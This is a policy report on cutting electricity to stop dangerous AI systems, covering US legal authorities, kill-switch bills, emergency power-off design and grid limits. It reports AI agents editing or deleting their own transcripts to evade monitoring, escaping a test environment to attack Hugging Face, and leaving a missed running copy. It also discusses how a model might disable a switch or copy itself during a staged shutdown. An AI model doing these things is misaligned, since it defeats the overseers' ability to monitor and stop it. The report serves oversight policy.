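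OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which an AI monitor watches the agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An automatic system could act within seconds, but it might also shut down harmless work by mistake. Stopping a single test run by mistake would cause much less disruption than disconnecting a data center.

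The main weakness of software controls is that the agent may be able to tamper with them. In the July incident, the agents worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. An AI monitor that relied on those transcripts could have missed the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers who studied the incident, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

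The best argument for keeping a power cut as a backup is that it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation or on accurate logs, and someone can open a breaker by hand even if the computer network is down. To keep running after a cut, a dangerous system would have to secure power, cooling and fuel, or persuade people to do it, which would give staff more chances to notice. But if the utility's breaker, the site's generators and the AI system all depend on the same compromised network, one intrusion could defeat every control at once.

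### Using electricity before there is an emergency

Control over electricity may be more useful for gradual oversight of AI than for an emergency shutdown. A company that wants several hundred megawatts from the grid has to apply, often years ahead. A government could require the application to state whether the site will train advanced models, who its main customers are, what backup power it has and which essential services would fail if it lost power. Officials would then have a list of sites, and some idea of what cutting power to them would do, before any crisis.

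A government could also make grid access conditional on the answers. Sites that refused an independent check of their shutdown procedures might get a slower connection or a less secure power supply. An AI safety or cybersecurity agency, rather than the grid operator, could judge whether a model was dangerous and tell the operator whether the site had passed.

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already treats one kind of computing differently from others. It has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more, and it can tell these customers to cut their demand to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If a customer declares some other use and the utility finds within five years that the customer is mining, different connection costs apply. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment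 to report their energy and water use every year, but not which programs they run.

Rules like these would work best on new training sites, which need large amounts of power and have few places to get it quickly. They would have less effect on companies that build their own gas plants, and almost none on a model that is already trained. At 20 kilowatts per copy, a 1 MW server room could run 50 copies, and Texas only asks new customers about their backup generators at 75 MW. A threshold low enough to cover that room would also cover many ordinary businesses, and would give officials a detailed view of private computing that they could misuse for surveillance or to favor particular companies.

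## Could US officials lawfully cut power to stop an AI system?

US officials probably could not lawfully cut power quickly to stop an AI system. No federal or Texas statute expressly lets an official cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing. A determined official might try to use some of the broader emergency laws, but each requires a further condition, such as a threat to the grid, a foreign connection or a declared disaster. A court could order a shutdown on firmer legal grounds, but someone would have to bring a case. Colgan and colleagues found no swift lawful route, broadly for these reasons.

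Suppose an AI system in a 300 MW data center in Texas is breaking into hospitals' computers, and the company running it can't or won't stop it. The grid has plenty of electricity that day, so the curtailment powers in SB 6 don't apply.

### Federal emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the Energy Department's main emergency power over electricity. It applies during a war, or when the secretary of energy determines that an emergency exists because of a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment or fuel, or "other causes". The secretary can then require temporary connections and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency. The secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing, so an order can take effect within hours.

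The department used this power several times in 2026 to get data centers off a strained grid. During the January winter storm, its orders let ERCOT, PJM and Duke Energy in the Carolinas call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. It issued more orders about backup generators in May, during the July heatwave, and in October. The orders go to a grid operator or utility, which passes the instruction on to the site.

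The purpose each time was to free up electricity for other customers, and a data center could comply with every server still running. The orders may even have helped keep the servers on. Under section 202(c), but not SB 6, an action needed to comply with an order doesn't count as a violation of environmental law, so a site that had used up its generators' permitted hours could lawfully keep running them.

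To use section 202(c) against the system in the example, the secretary would have to rely on "other causes". On a broad reading, the section covers an emergency with any cause, and attacks on hospitals surely qualify. But the phrase comes at the end of a list of electricity problems, and courts usually read a general phrase in light of the list before it. In *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978), a case about the 1973 oil embargo, a federal appeals court described the section as "aimed at situations in which demand for electricity exceeds supply". The Energy Department's own regulation defines an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity.

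The department has since interpreted "emergency" more broadly. In May 2025 it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running past its planned closing date, and Michigan challenged the order in court. But that dispute was still about whether the region had enough power.

A bigger obstacle is that the secretary can require connecting, generating and delivering power, but the list doesn't include disconnecting a customer. In a shortage, an order to deliver power to households implies delivering less to someone else. That reasoning doesn't apply without a shortage, because cutting off the data center wouldn't deliver power to anyone. This section of the law also gives the secretary no clear power to make a site stop its own generators.

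### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

If the AI system starts breaking into the computers that control power plants, section 215A of the same act could apply. Congress added this section in 2015 to deal with "grid security emergencies", which include the occurrence or imminent danger of a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts the grid's essential equipment and seriously harms its reliability.

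The president must first identify the emergency in a written directive. The secretary of energy can then order any emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid. The order can bind NERC, its regional bodies and any "owner, user, or operator" of that infrastructure. It expires after 15 days unless the president and secretary renew it.

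A data center that draws 300 MW from a transmission line could well be a "user". The section doesn't define "emergency measures" either, so the secretary could argue that cutting grid power isn't enough when the attack continues on diesel generators, and that the site must shut those down too. This is probably the best argument in federal electricity law for shutting off all of a site's power.

The section is also untested; no president is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency. A lawyer for the data center could argue that an act isn't "malicious" if no human meant any harm, or that generators behind an open breaker aren't part of the grid. The section also wouldn't help the hospitals in the original example, because the attack on them doesn't threaten the grid.

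### Powers over property, industry and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US economic sanctions, lets the president block or prohibit the use of property, which could include servers, generators and fuel. An order can take effect the day the president signs it, and it binds anyone under US jurisdiction. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

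However, IEEPA covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and its peacetime powers reach only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If foreign hackers had taken over the AI system and were renting the servers, the act might fit quite well. If an American company had lost control of its own model on its own machines, the government would have to find a foreign connection. A foreign investor's stake might count as the property interest, because the Treasury interprets "interest" very broadly, but it wouldn't make the threat foreign. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok.

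The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defense contracts first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The president might try to use it to allocate electricity or computing away from the data center. But the president generally has to find that a material is scarce before controlling its distribution in the civilian market, and electricity isn't scarce in the example. In January 2001 the Clinton administration used the act for the opposite of a cutoff, to make gas suppliers keep delivering to a nearly bankrupt California utility. The act does protect companies from damages for obeying an order, which would matter a lot to a utility worried about being sued. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

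The federal government has already taken advanced models offline without cutting their electricity. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

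That worked because Anthropic complied, and it stopped people from using the models but did not shut down the computers. An export order would do little about a system that had locked out its developer.

In a severe enough emergency, a president might order a cutoff without a statute authorizing it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the ruling came eight weeks after the seizure. An unlawful cutoff could therefore achieve its purpose before a court reversed it. A utility would still have to be willing to open the breaker, and its lawyers would have about an hour to decide whether the company could be sued for obeying.

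### A Texas governor's disaster powers

Texas law gives the governor one of the broadest definitions of a disaster. Chapter 418 of the state's Government Code defines it as the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe damage from any natural or man-made cause, and lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. An AI system breaking into hospitals across the state would plausibly qualify.

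Once the governor declares a disaster, the governor's orders take effect immediately and have the force of law. The governor may "commandeer or use any private property" if necessary to cope with the disaster. The governor can also control who enters and occupies premises in the disaster area and limit the sale and transport of combustibles, which would seem to include diesel. Read literally, these powers could allow the governor to send state troopers into a data center's generator yard and block fuel deliveries.

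No Texas governor is known to have used these powers this way. A court might doubt that commandeering a generator to switch it off counts as "using" it. The state would also have to compensate the owner, which could cost millions of dollars a day. The powers end at the state line, so a governor could not use them to stop a copy of the model in Oklahoma.

### When a utility can disconnect a customer on its own

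A utility can sometimes cut power without an official's order. Under Public Utility Commission of Texas rules, it can disconnect a customer without notice where a known dangerous condition exists, or where someone has tampered with the meter or stolen power. Disconnection for an unpaid bill normally requires at least ten days' notice.

"Dangerous condition" normally means an electrical hazard, such as damaged equipment. A utility that used the phrase to justify cutting power to a dangerous AI system would take a considerable risk, because it has a duty to serve customers without discrimination and the data center could sue for enormous losses. It would probably want a court order or a government promise of protection first. Even if the utility cut the power, the site's generators would start as usual.

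Officials have more control where a city owns the utility, as in Los Angeles, Austin and San Antonio. In August 2020 the mayor of Los Angeles authorized the city to cut water and power to houses that hosted large parties during the pandemic, and the city did so at a house in the Hollywood Hills. It cut the power to stop what people were doing on the premises, not to protect the grid, and officials cutting power to an AI system would be doing the same. A data center, however, would probably have diesel generators and be better able to afford lawyers.

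### Court orders

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can require the data center's operator to stop the servers, the generators and the batteries. It is therefore the most complete of the existing powers, and in many cases it has the firmest legal basis.

A hospital could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which lets victims seek an injunction. If waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. A judge might sign it the same day, but only after lawyers have identified a defendant, gathered sworn evidence and found the machines.

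The order binds the defendant, its staff and anyone acting together with the defendant, once they know about the order. The AI system isn't a legal person, so the hospital would have to sue the company running it or the building's operator. Either could be fined or jailed for contempt if it disobeyed the order.

Courts have helped stop harmful software before. In April 2011 the Justice Department got a restraining order in Connecticut against the people behind Coreflood, a program that had infected about two million computers. The order let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. The government didn't need to cut power to do this, and Coreflood couldn't move itself to new servers while the lawyers prepared the case.

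It is less clear that a judge could order an uninvolved utility to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge require a phone company to assist in a criminal investigation under the All Writs Act, partly because helping was not very burdensome. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI, which dropped the case before higher courts could settle how far the act goes. Opening a breaker is ordinary work for a utility, so an order to do so seems closer to the phone company's case than to Apple's. But the burden would be much greater if the breaker also supplied a hundred other tenants.

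The table compares these powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority over reactors is separate and doesn't extend to a data center's generators.

| Power | What triggers it | Who must obey | Likely speed | Does it reach onsite generation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Grid operators, utilities and plant owners | Hours | It can make generators run, but probably can't stop them |
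| Section 215A | An actual or imminent attack on the grid, identified by the president | Owners, users and operators of critical grid infrastructure | Hours | Arguably; untested |
| IEEPA | A foreign threat, plus a foreign interest in the property | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Hours to days | Yes, if the foreign connection exists |
| Defense Production Act | A national defense need, and often scarcity | Companies that receive the order | Days | Possibly; untested |
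| Texas disaster powers | A disaster declaration | People and companies in Texas | Hours | Probably, with compensation; untested |
| Utility's own grounds | An electrical hazard, theft or nonpayment | Nobody; the utility acts itself | Minutes to weeks | No |
| Injunction | A lawsuit showing imminent harm | The defendant and those acting with it | A day or more | Yes |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

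Several bills in Congress would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely.

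A model is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually.

Four kinds of incident would let DHS issue an emergency order, if they happen outside structured testing:

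- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by removing safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

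The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning of one isn't enough. But two of the four types of incident are themselves warning signs, so the secretary could act if a model were caught hiding its actions, even before it had hurt anyone.

The order must be proportionate. DHS would consider building graduated steps into its rules, starting with limiting a model's speed, users or computing power, then disabling a capability, and finally suspending the model or shutting it down. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records.

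The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't say that going to court suspends the order, so the company would presumably have to persuade the judges to suspend it.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns the minimum $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would ruin it quickly. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could keep operating while paying about 15 percent of its revenue in fines. DHS could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which might worry a rich company more.

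The bill puts all of these duties on the company that operates the AI system, and none on utilities, grid operators, gas plant owners or landlords that only rent out space and power. Anadolu Agency notes that DHS would have no direct access to the company's servers. A cloud company that sells access to a covered model might have to comply and might also own the generators, but its duty would come from operating the model.

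The bill has some large gaps. In Colgan and colleagues' example of the leased servers, the mid-sized firm running the system would probably earn too little to be covered, while the original developer would be covered but wouldn't control the machines. The bill might also have missed the incident that inspired it, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and one of the models was unreleased, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs.

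### The other bills, and where they stand

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, says his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would operate the switch. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits, and the bill could still go through the normal process, though some headlines said the Senate had blocked it.

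The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder than its name suggests. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards and guidelines for organizations on tracking the AI agents they use and monitoring what those agents do. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on September 3 that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing the bill that day. But two weeks later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not formally introduced.

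The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on auditing AI developers, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover harm that hasn't happened yet, and it could apply to a model still in training. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The same month, three other House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and California's governor published recommendations that included a state shutdown power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither proposal defines what evidence would justify an order.

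None of these measures is law. The AI Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors by late October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3. If it isn't, he can reintroduce it in the next House, where he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat and his party will have at least 259 seats.

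President Donald Trump may be harder to persuade, since in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Any shutdown law before 2029 would therefore probably need either his signature or many Republican votes.

### The dispute over shutdown powers

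Critics worry most about who would control the switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandated kill switch for any communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also sees a First Amendment problem, because AI models produce and carry speech. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010, and its backers gave up partly over the same fear. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

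The AI Kill Switch Act has safeguards, including proportionate orders, a report to Congress and court review, but they mostly take effect after the order. No judge sees the evidence beforehand, and a phrase such as "concealment of ... intention" is broad enough for an official to decide that it covers a model he dislikes. However, the June export controls showed that the executive branch can already take a model offline for everyone, under a law that gives courts very little role. The bill's procedure looks fairly restrained by comparison, though it would add to the existing power rather than replace it.

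Kennedy's version avoids this objection by leaving the switch with the company, but nobody can force the company to use it. Paul complained that the mandate was too open-ended. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy said another study could cause further delay.

The sponsors' main answer is that companies have no legal duty today to be able to stop their own models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the House bill, compared it to keeping "a foot ready at the brake". Rep. Ted Lieu stressed urgency in an August interview, saying that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A supporter quoted by Lieu's office added that developers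 who can shut down their agents will win customers. If so, companies already have a good reason to build the switch, and the law would matter mainly for those that don't build one.

Thierer also doubts the switch would work. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law fast enough against a cyberattack, and expects companies to do only the federal minimum instead of competing on safety. Semafor raises the more basic problem that a capable model may know about the switch and, before anyone uses it, disable it, hide its motives or copy itself elsewhere.

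The bill would deal with part of this by letting DHS inspect a company's systems after an order, which would help if the company lied or, like OpenAI in July, missed a running copy. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism is a little unfair to this bill, which requires a working shutdown mechanism, but it is right about the worst case. A company that has lost control of its model can't obey the order, and a fine of $20 million a day doesn't help it regain control.

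## What would extend a shutdown order to onsite power, and at what risk?

Four measures could extend a shutdown order to a data center's own generators and batteries: a register of onsite power, an emergency power-off for the whole site, shutdown duties in permits and contracts, and regular drills. Most could build on existing rules for fire safety or grid reliability. However, a switch that can stop every computer at a large site would also be useful to anyone who wants to cause a blackout.

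### A register of generators and batteries

Before officials can shut off a site's power, they need to know where it comes from. A useful register would list every generator, battery and gas connection, how much of the site each can run and for how long, and where the controls are.

A state utility commission or grid operator could keep the register, and Texas already has parts of one. SB 6 makes new large customers disclose their backup generation. ERCOT also requires large electronic loads energizing after June 23, 2025 to first complete a technical survey that includes a section on backup power. ERCOT wants this information to predict how a site will react to a voltage dip, so it would have to add questions about how to shut the site down.

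Backup generators that never synchronize with the grid don't have to go through the interconnection process, even if they are larger than 10 MW, according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025). This makes sense for grid safety, since they can't disturb anyone else on the grid. But the exemption also covers many of the diesel generators that would keep servers running after a disconnection.

Air permits could fill much of this gap, because large engines and turbines usually need them. Virginia's environmental agency already publishes the permits it issues to data centers. Batteries emit nothing, so they would need a separate disclosure rule.

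Some writers on AI safety have suggested mapping sites' backup power and shutdown controls before a crisis, but no state appears to have put all of this information into one register. Such a register would be the cheapest of the four measures, but it would have to be confidential, because a list of the places where someone can stop each large data center would help a saboteur.

### The emergency power-off button

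Many data centers already have a button that cuts all power to the computers in a room, whatever its source. Firefighters need it because live electrical equipment can kill them. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that US states adopt in various editions, covers computer rooms. It calls for controls that disconnect the room's electronic equipment and its dedicated cooling. If the room contains a UPS, the controls must also disconnect the battery from the equipment it supplies.

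An emergency power-off (EPO) opens the circuits between the power sources and the servers, so it cuts off the servers whether their power comes from the grid, a battery or a gas turbine. The generators outside may keep running for a while with nothing to supply.

Stopping the generators is routine too. The US standard for emergency generators, NFPA 110, requires a manual stop outside the generator room. Recent editions of the electrical code also require a shutdown control that keeps the engine from restarting until someone resets the control.

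The code has closed a similar gap before. When firefighters cut the grid supply to a house with solar panels, the wires from the roof could stay live while the sun shone. Since 2014, the code has required a rapid shutdown control for solar systems on buildings.

A site-wide EPO would link all these controls. It would disconnect every computer hall, stop the generators and keep them from restarting, isolate the batteries and close the gas plant's fuel valves. Some equipment would have to stay on:

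- Fire pumps need power during a fire.
- A large lithium battery needs its cooling and fire detection even after staff disconnect it.
- The hot rotor of a large gas turbine has to keep turning slowly, with oil in its bearings, or it can warp.

State or local governments would have to add the requirement to their codes, and owners would have to install the equipment. No state or local government appears to require a site-wide version as a safeguard against AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require one either.

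Fire-safety systems are good evidence that a full power shutdown is technically routine, but weaker evidence that the largest AI sites could do one today. Article 645 is optional, so a designer can follow the ordinary wiring rules instead and leave out the shutoff button. Where the button exists, it usually cuts power to only one room or zone.

Owners often leave out the emergency power-off button because people press it by mistake, sometimes thinking it opens the door. Common safeguards include a hinged cover, a key, or two buttons that someone must press together. Some systems sound an alarm for several seconds before cutting the power, so that staff can cancel. The delay would hardly matter in an AI emergency, but the ability to cancel could be a problem if the person at the controls didn't want the system to stop.

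An accidental shutdown can be very expensive. In May 2017, an engineer disconnected power at a British Airways data center, and the uncontrolled reconnection damaged equipment. The failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers.

### Duties in agreements, permits and gas contracts

A shutdown duty could also go into the documents that a data center needs to get power. The duty would cover different power sources depending on which document contained it.

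| Where the duty is written | Grid supply | Diesel generators | Gas plant | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection agreement | Yes | Only with an added term | Only with an added term | Only with an added term |
| Air permit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gas contract | No | No | Yes | No |
| Electrical or fire code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A connection agreement could require the customer to shut down its onsite sources when a named agency orders it. The utility and the customer would have to accept this term, and a state commission or FERC might have to approve it. Agreements already require shutdown hardware, such as SPP's remote disconnection equipment and the breaker that Texas requires at some co-located sites, but this hardware acts only on the grid connection. Grid operators have little reason to ask for more, because a site running on its own power no longer burdens the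 grid. If the customer broke the agreement, the utility could keep the site disconnected from the grid, but that wouldn't stop the generators.

Air permits, which state environmental agencies issue, would also apply to permanently islanded sites. Many states have emergency plans that let officials order large polluters to cut back when the air becomes dangerous, and Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the federal government act against pollution that poses an imminent and substantial danger. Officials could use these powers to stop onsite generators, but only on the basis of emissions. A permit condition based on what an AI model does would probably need a new law.

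The pipeline or local gas company could agree in a gas contract to close the valve on an agency's order. Interruptible gas service is a partial model, since its customers accept in advance that their supply may stop. The gas company would want legal protection before it cut off a paying customer. No regulator or company appears to have adopted any of these three duties as a way to control AI.

The electrical or fire code has the widest reach, but it would only require that the switch exist. Many local codes let an official order a building's utility service disconnected to remove an immediate hazard to life or property, but a court might not accept that an AI system attacking hospitals in another state is such a hazard.

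### Agreed procedures and drills

A written procedure would specify who can give the order, how staff check that it is genuine, which systems must stay on, and who confirms that the computers have stopped. The data center's operator, its utility, the fire department and an agency with legal authority would all have to agree to it.

Shutdown drills could build on existing practice. Data center staff regularly test their generators, grid operators rehearse restarting the grid after a blackout, and NERC runs a large security exercise, GridEx, every two years. A shutdown drill could start as a tabletop discussion, then move to one computer hall and eventually to the whole site. No company appears to have published the results of a full power shutdown drill at a large AI site.

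In the final stage, a four-hour shutdown of a 300 MW site would cost about $1.6 million in lost revenue, at the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius for computing in Vineland. A site that trains AI models could save its work first and hold the drill during planned maintenance, but a cloud site would have more trouble finding a suitable time.

### An off switch is also a target

Smart electricity meters raised this problem years ago. Britain planned to replace 47 million meters with ones that energy companies could switch off remotely, mainly to move customers who didn't pay their bills onto prepayment. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, warned that an attacker who gained control of the system could black out millions of homes. They discussed four kinds of protection:

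- Shared control would require two or more organizations to approve a critical command.
- Backup keys, held offline, could override a stolen cryptographic key.
- Rate limits would restrict how many customers a command could affect in a given time.
- A local override would let people on site undo a false command.

The first three would suit data centers well, but a local override is harder to adapt. A household with a hacked meter should be able to turn its power back on, but an AI system's operator might use the same override to defeat a valid order. As a compromise, staff could restore cooling and safety equipment themselves but would need outside approval to restart the servers.

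Anderson and Fuloria also opposed using compulsory remote cutoffs to reduce demand in a shortage. They suggested that the energy company instead raise the price tenfold for two hours, from 15 to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour, so that customers with batteries would switch to them. This is a good way to handle a shortage, but it would not stop a dangerous AI system, because an operator that wanted to keep the system running could pay the higher price.

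Britain's smart-meter system later included versions of the first and third protections. A disconnection command needs approval from both the energy supplier and a central communications company, which can hold back commands if it receives unusually many.

Later attacks justified the concern. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. In 2017, malware reached the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A shutdown system can therefore fail by stopping a site that should be running or by not working when needed.

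Researchers have disagreed about how much damage an attacker could do by controlling demand. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton used simulations to argue that suddenly changing the demand of many household appliances at once could cause large blackouts. The next year, Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick found that the automatic protections on a large North American grid would make a complete blackout much harder to cause. But large data centers concentrate far more demand behind far fewer switches than household appliances do.

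The data center's owner would probably pay to secure these switches, but households would suffer much of the harm if an attacker used one to destabilize the grid. Systems are much harder to protect when incentives conflict, as Anderson and Fuloria wrote in *Smart meter security*.

### How many sites can Texas drop at once?

Even an authorized shutdown could destabilize the grid if it covered too many sites. A sudden loss of demand pushes the frequency up, and more equipment may then disconnect. ERCOT (2025) assumed that its grid could tolerate a sudden loss of up to 2,600 MW of demand. People still quote that figure, but ERCOT has since raised it to 3,200 MW (*Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads*, 2026).

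| Demand per site | Sites within 3,200 MW | Sites within the older 2,600 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 32 | 26 |
| 300 MW | 10 | 8 |
| 500 MW | 6 | 5 |
| 1,000 MW | 3 | 2 |

The rotors on the grid in the earlier example hold 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. If that grid suddenly lost 3,200 MW of demand, its frequency would initially rise at 60 × 3,200 ÷ (2 × 200,000), or 0.48 hertz per second.

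The limit depends on grid conditions. For its original analysis, ERCOT chose the most limiting case in its records, 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when power plants and batteries had unusually little room to reduce their net output. It also assumed that the lost demand would not come back. Under less restrictive conditions, the grid could probably tolerate a larger loss. The limit is also specific to Texas. The eastern grid is much larger and stores more energy in its spinning rotors, so the same loss would change its frequency less.

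*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, June 2026) presents ERCOT's proposal to write the 3,200 MW limit into its planning rules. ERCOT already requires newer projects to connect so that certain single faults can't cut off more than 1,000 MW. A 1,200 MW campus built under this rule may therefore have more than one grid connection for officials to open.

Some clusters of data centers could exceed the limit without any order. ERCOT identified four groups of large customers, two in West Texas and two in North Texas, that might disconnect together after one fault. At full approved capacity, each group could drop roughly 5,400 to 6,000 MW, according to *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026). None of the groups was drawing more than 3,200 MW at the time.

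Officials who wanted to disconnect more than the limit would have to do it in stages, giving power plants time to reduce their output between stages. An event in December 2022 gives a rough idea of how long that takes. After faults in West Texas, about 1,560 MW of demand disappeared, most of it not from data centers. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that the frequency rose to 60.235 hertz and took 12 minutes and 27 seconds to recover, and that 112 MW of generation tripped.

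Suppose officials want to disconnect forty 300 MW sites, or 12,000 MW in total. They could cut ten at a time, which is 3,000 MW per stage, and wait about 12.5 minutes between stages:

3 waits × 12.5 minutes ≈ 37 minutes

This is probably optimistic, since each stage is almost twice as large as the 2022 event. Cutting 3,000 MW would also leave almost no margin if lightning hit a line at the same moment. An AI system running at all forty sites would have at least half an hour's warning at the last ten, more than enough time to copy a one-terabyte model over a fast connection. Cutting every site's network links first would prevent that copying.

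The limit applies only to demand on the public grid. Officials could shut down any number of permanently islanded sites at once without affecting the grid's frequency. The same is true of sites that have already switched to their own generators, as long as the grid has adjusted to the loss of their demand.

Henry (2026) notes in *Large Load Risk* that grid operators also have to manage how quickly large loads return. If ten 300 MW sites came back together, each at SPP's limit of 20 MW per minute, they would add 200 MW a minute for 15 minutes.

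### Remote control or a person at the switch?

A remote command can stop a site in seconds. If staff are on duty and cooperate, a phone call and a manual shutdown might take ten minutes. If they refuse or nobody answers, police or other officials have to travel there, which could take hours.

That difference matters little when people take much longer to notice a problem and decide what to do, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026. A remote switch would have saved them a few minutes.

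Manual control is also safer because staff can see whether someone is working on the equipment and check that cooling pumps and fire systems stay on. They can also carry out the order when the site's computer network is down or compromised. A hacker can't reach a switch that has no network connection, but might deceive the person who operates it.

Misuse of a local switch would normally affect only one site. A remote system that controlled twenty 300 MW sites could remove 6,000 MW at once, almost twice ERCOT's limit. It would also let an official shut down a company's computers for political reasons without persuading anyone on site to help.

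For most staffed sites, it is probably better to send the order remotely and have people carry it out. An agency would issue a signed order, a second organization would confirm it, and two people at the site would open the circuits and stop the generators. Remote control is easier to justify at a site with no staff or an uncooperative owner. Even there, a rate limit should keep one command from disconnecting more demand than the grid can lose at once.

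### What developers would object to

The dispute over Texas's ride-through rule shows the objections developers would likely raise. Some companies challenged ERCOT's authority over customers and also argued that the rule was unfairly retroactive. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) list the power companies Vistra and Intersect among them, and ERCOT disagreed.

Delay may worry developers more than the cost of equipment. Participants at a July 2025 symposium said developers needed certainty that new technical models and fixes wouldn't delay their grid connections (University of Texas at Austin, 2025). At the Vineland price, a one-month delay to a 300 MW site would cost about $290 million in revenue, probably far more than the switches and wiring. Regulators could reduce this cost by approving a few standard designs in advance.

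The reliability objection is harder to answer. Engineers design data centers so that no single failure can stop the whole site, and a site-wide emergency power-off (EPO) system adds a control that can. If each site's system went off by mistake once every 50 years, 100 sites would have an average of two false shutdowns a year, perhaps including one at a site that serves hospitals. Separate controls for each building would limit the damage from a mistake, but staff would need longer to shut down the whole site.

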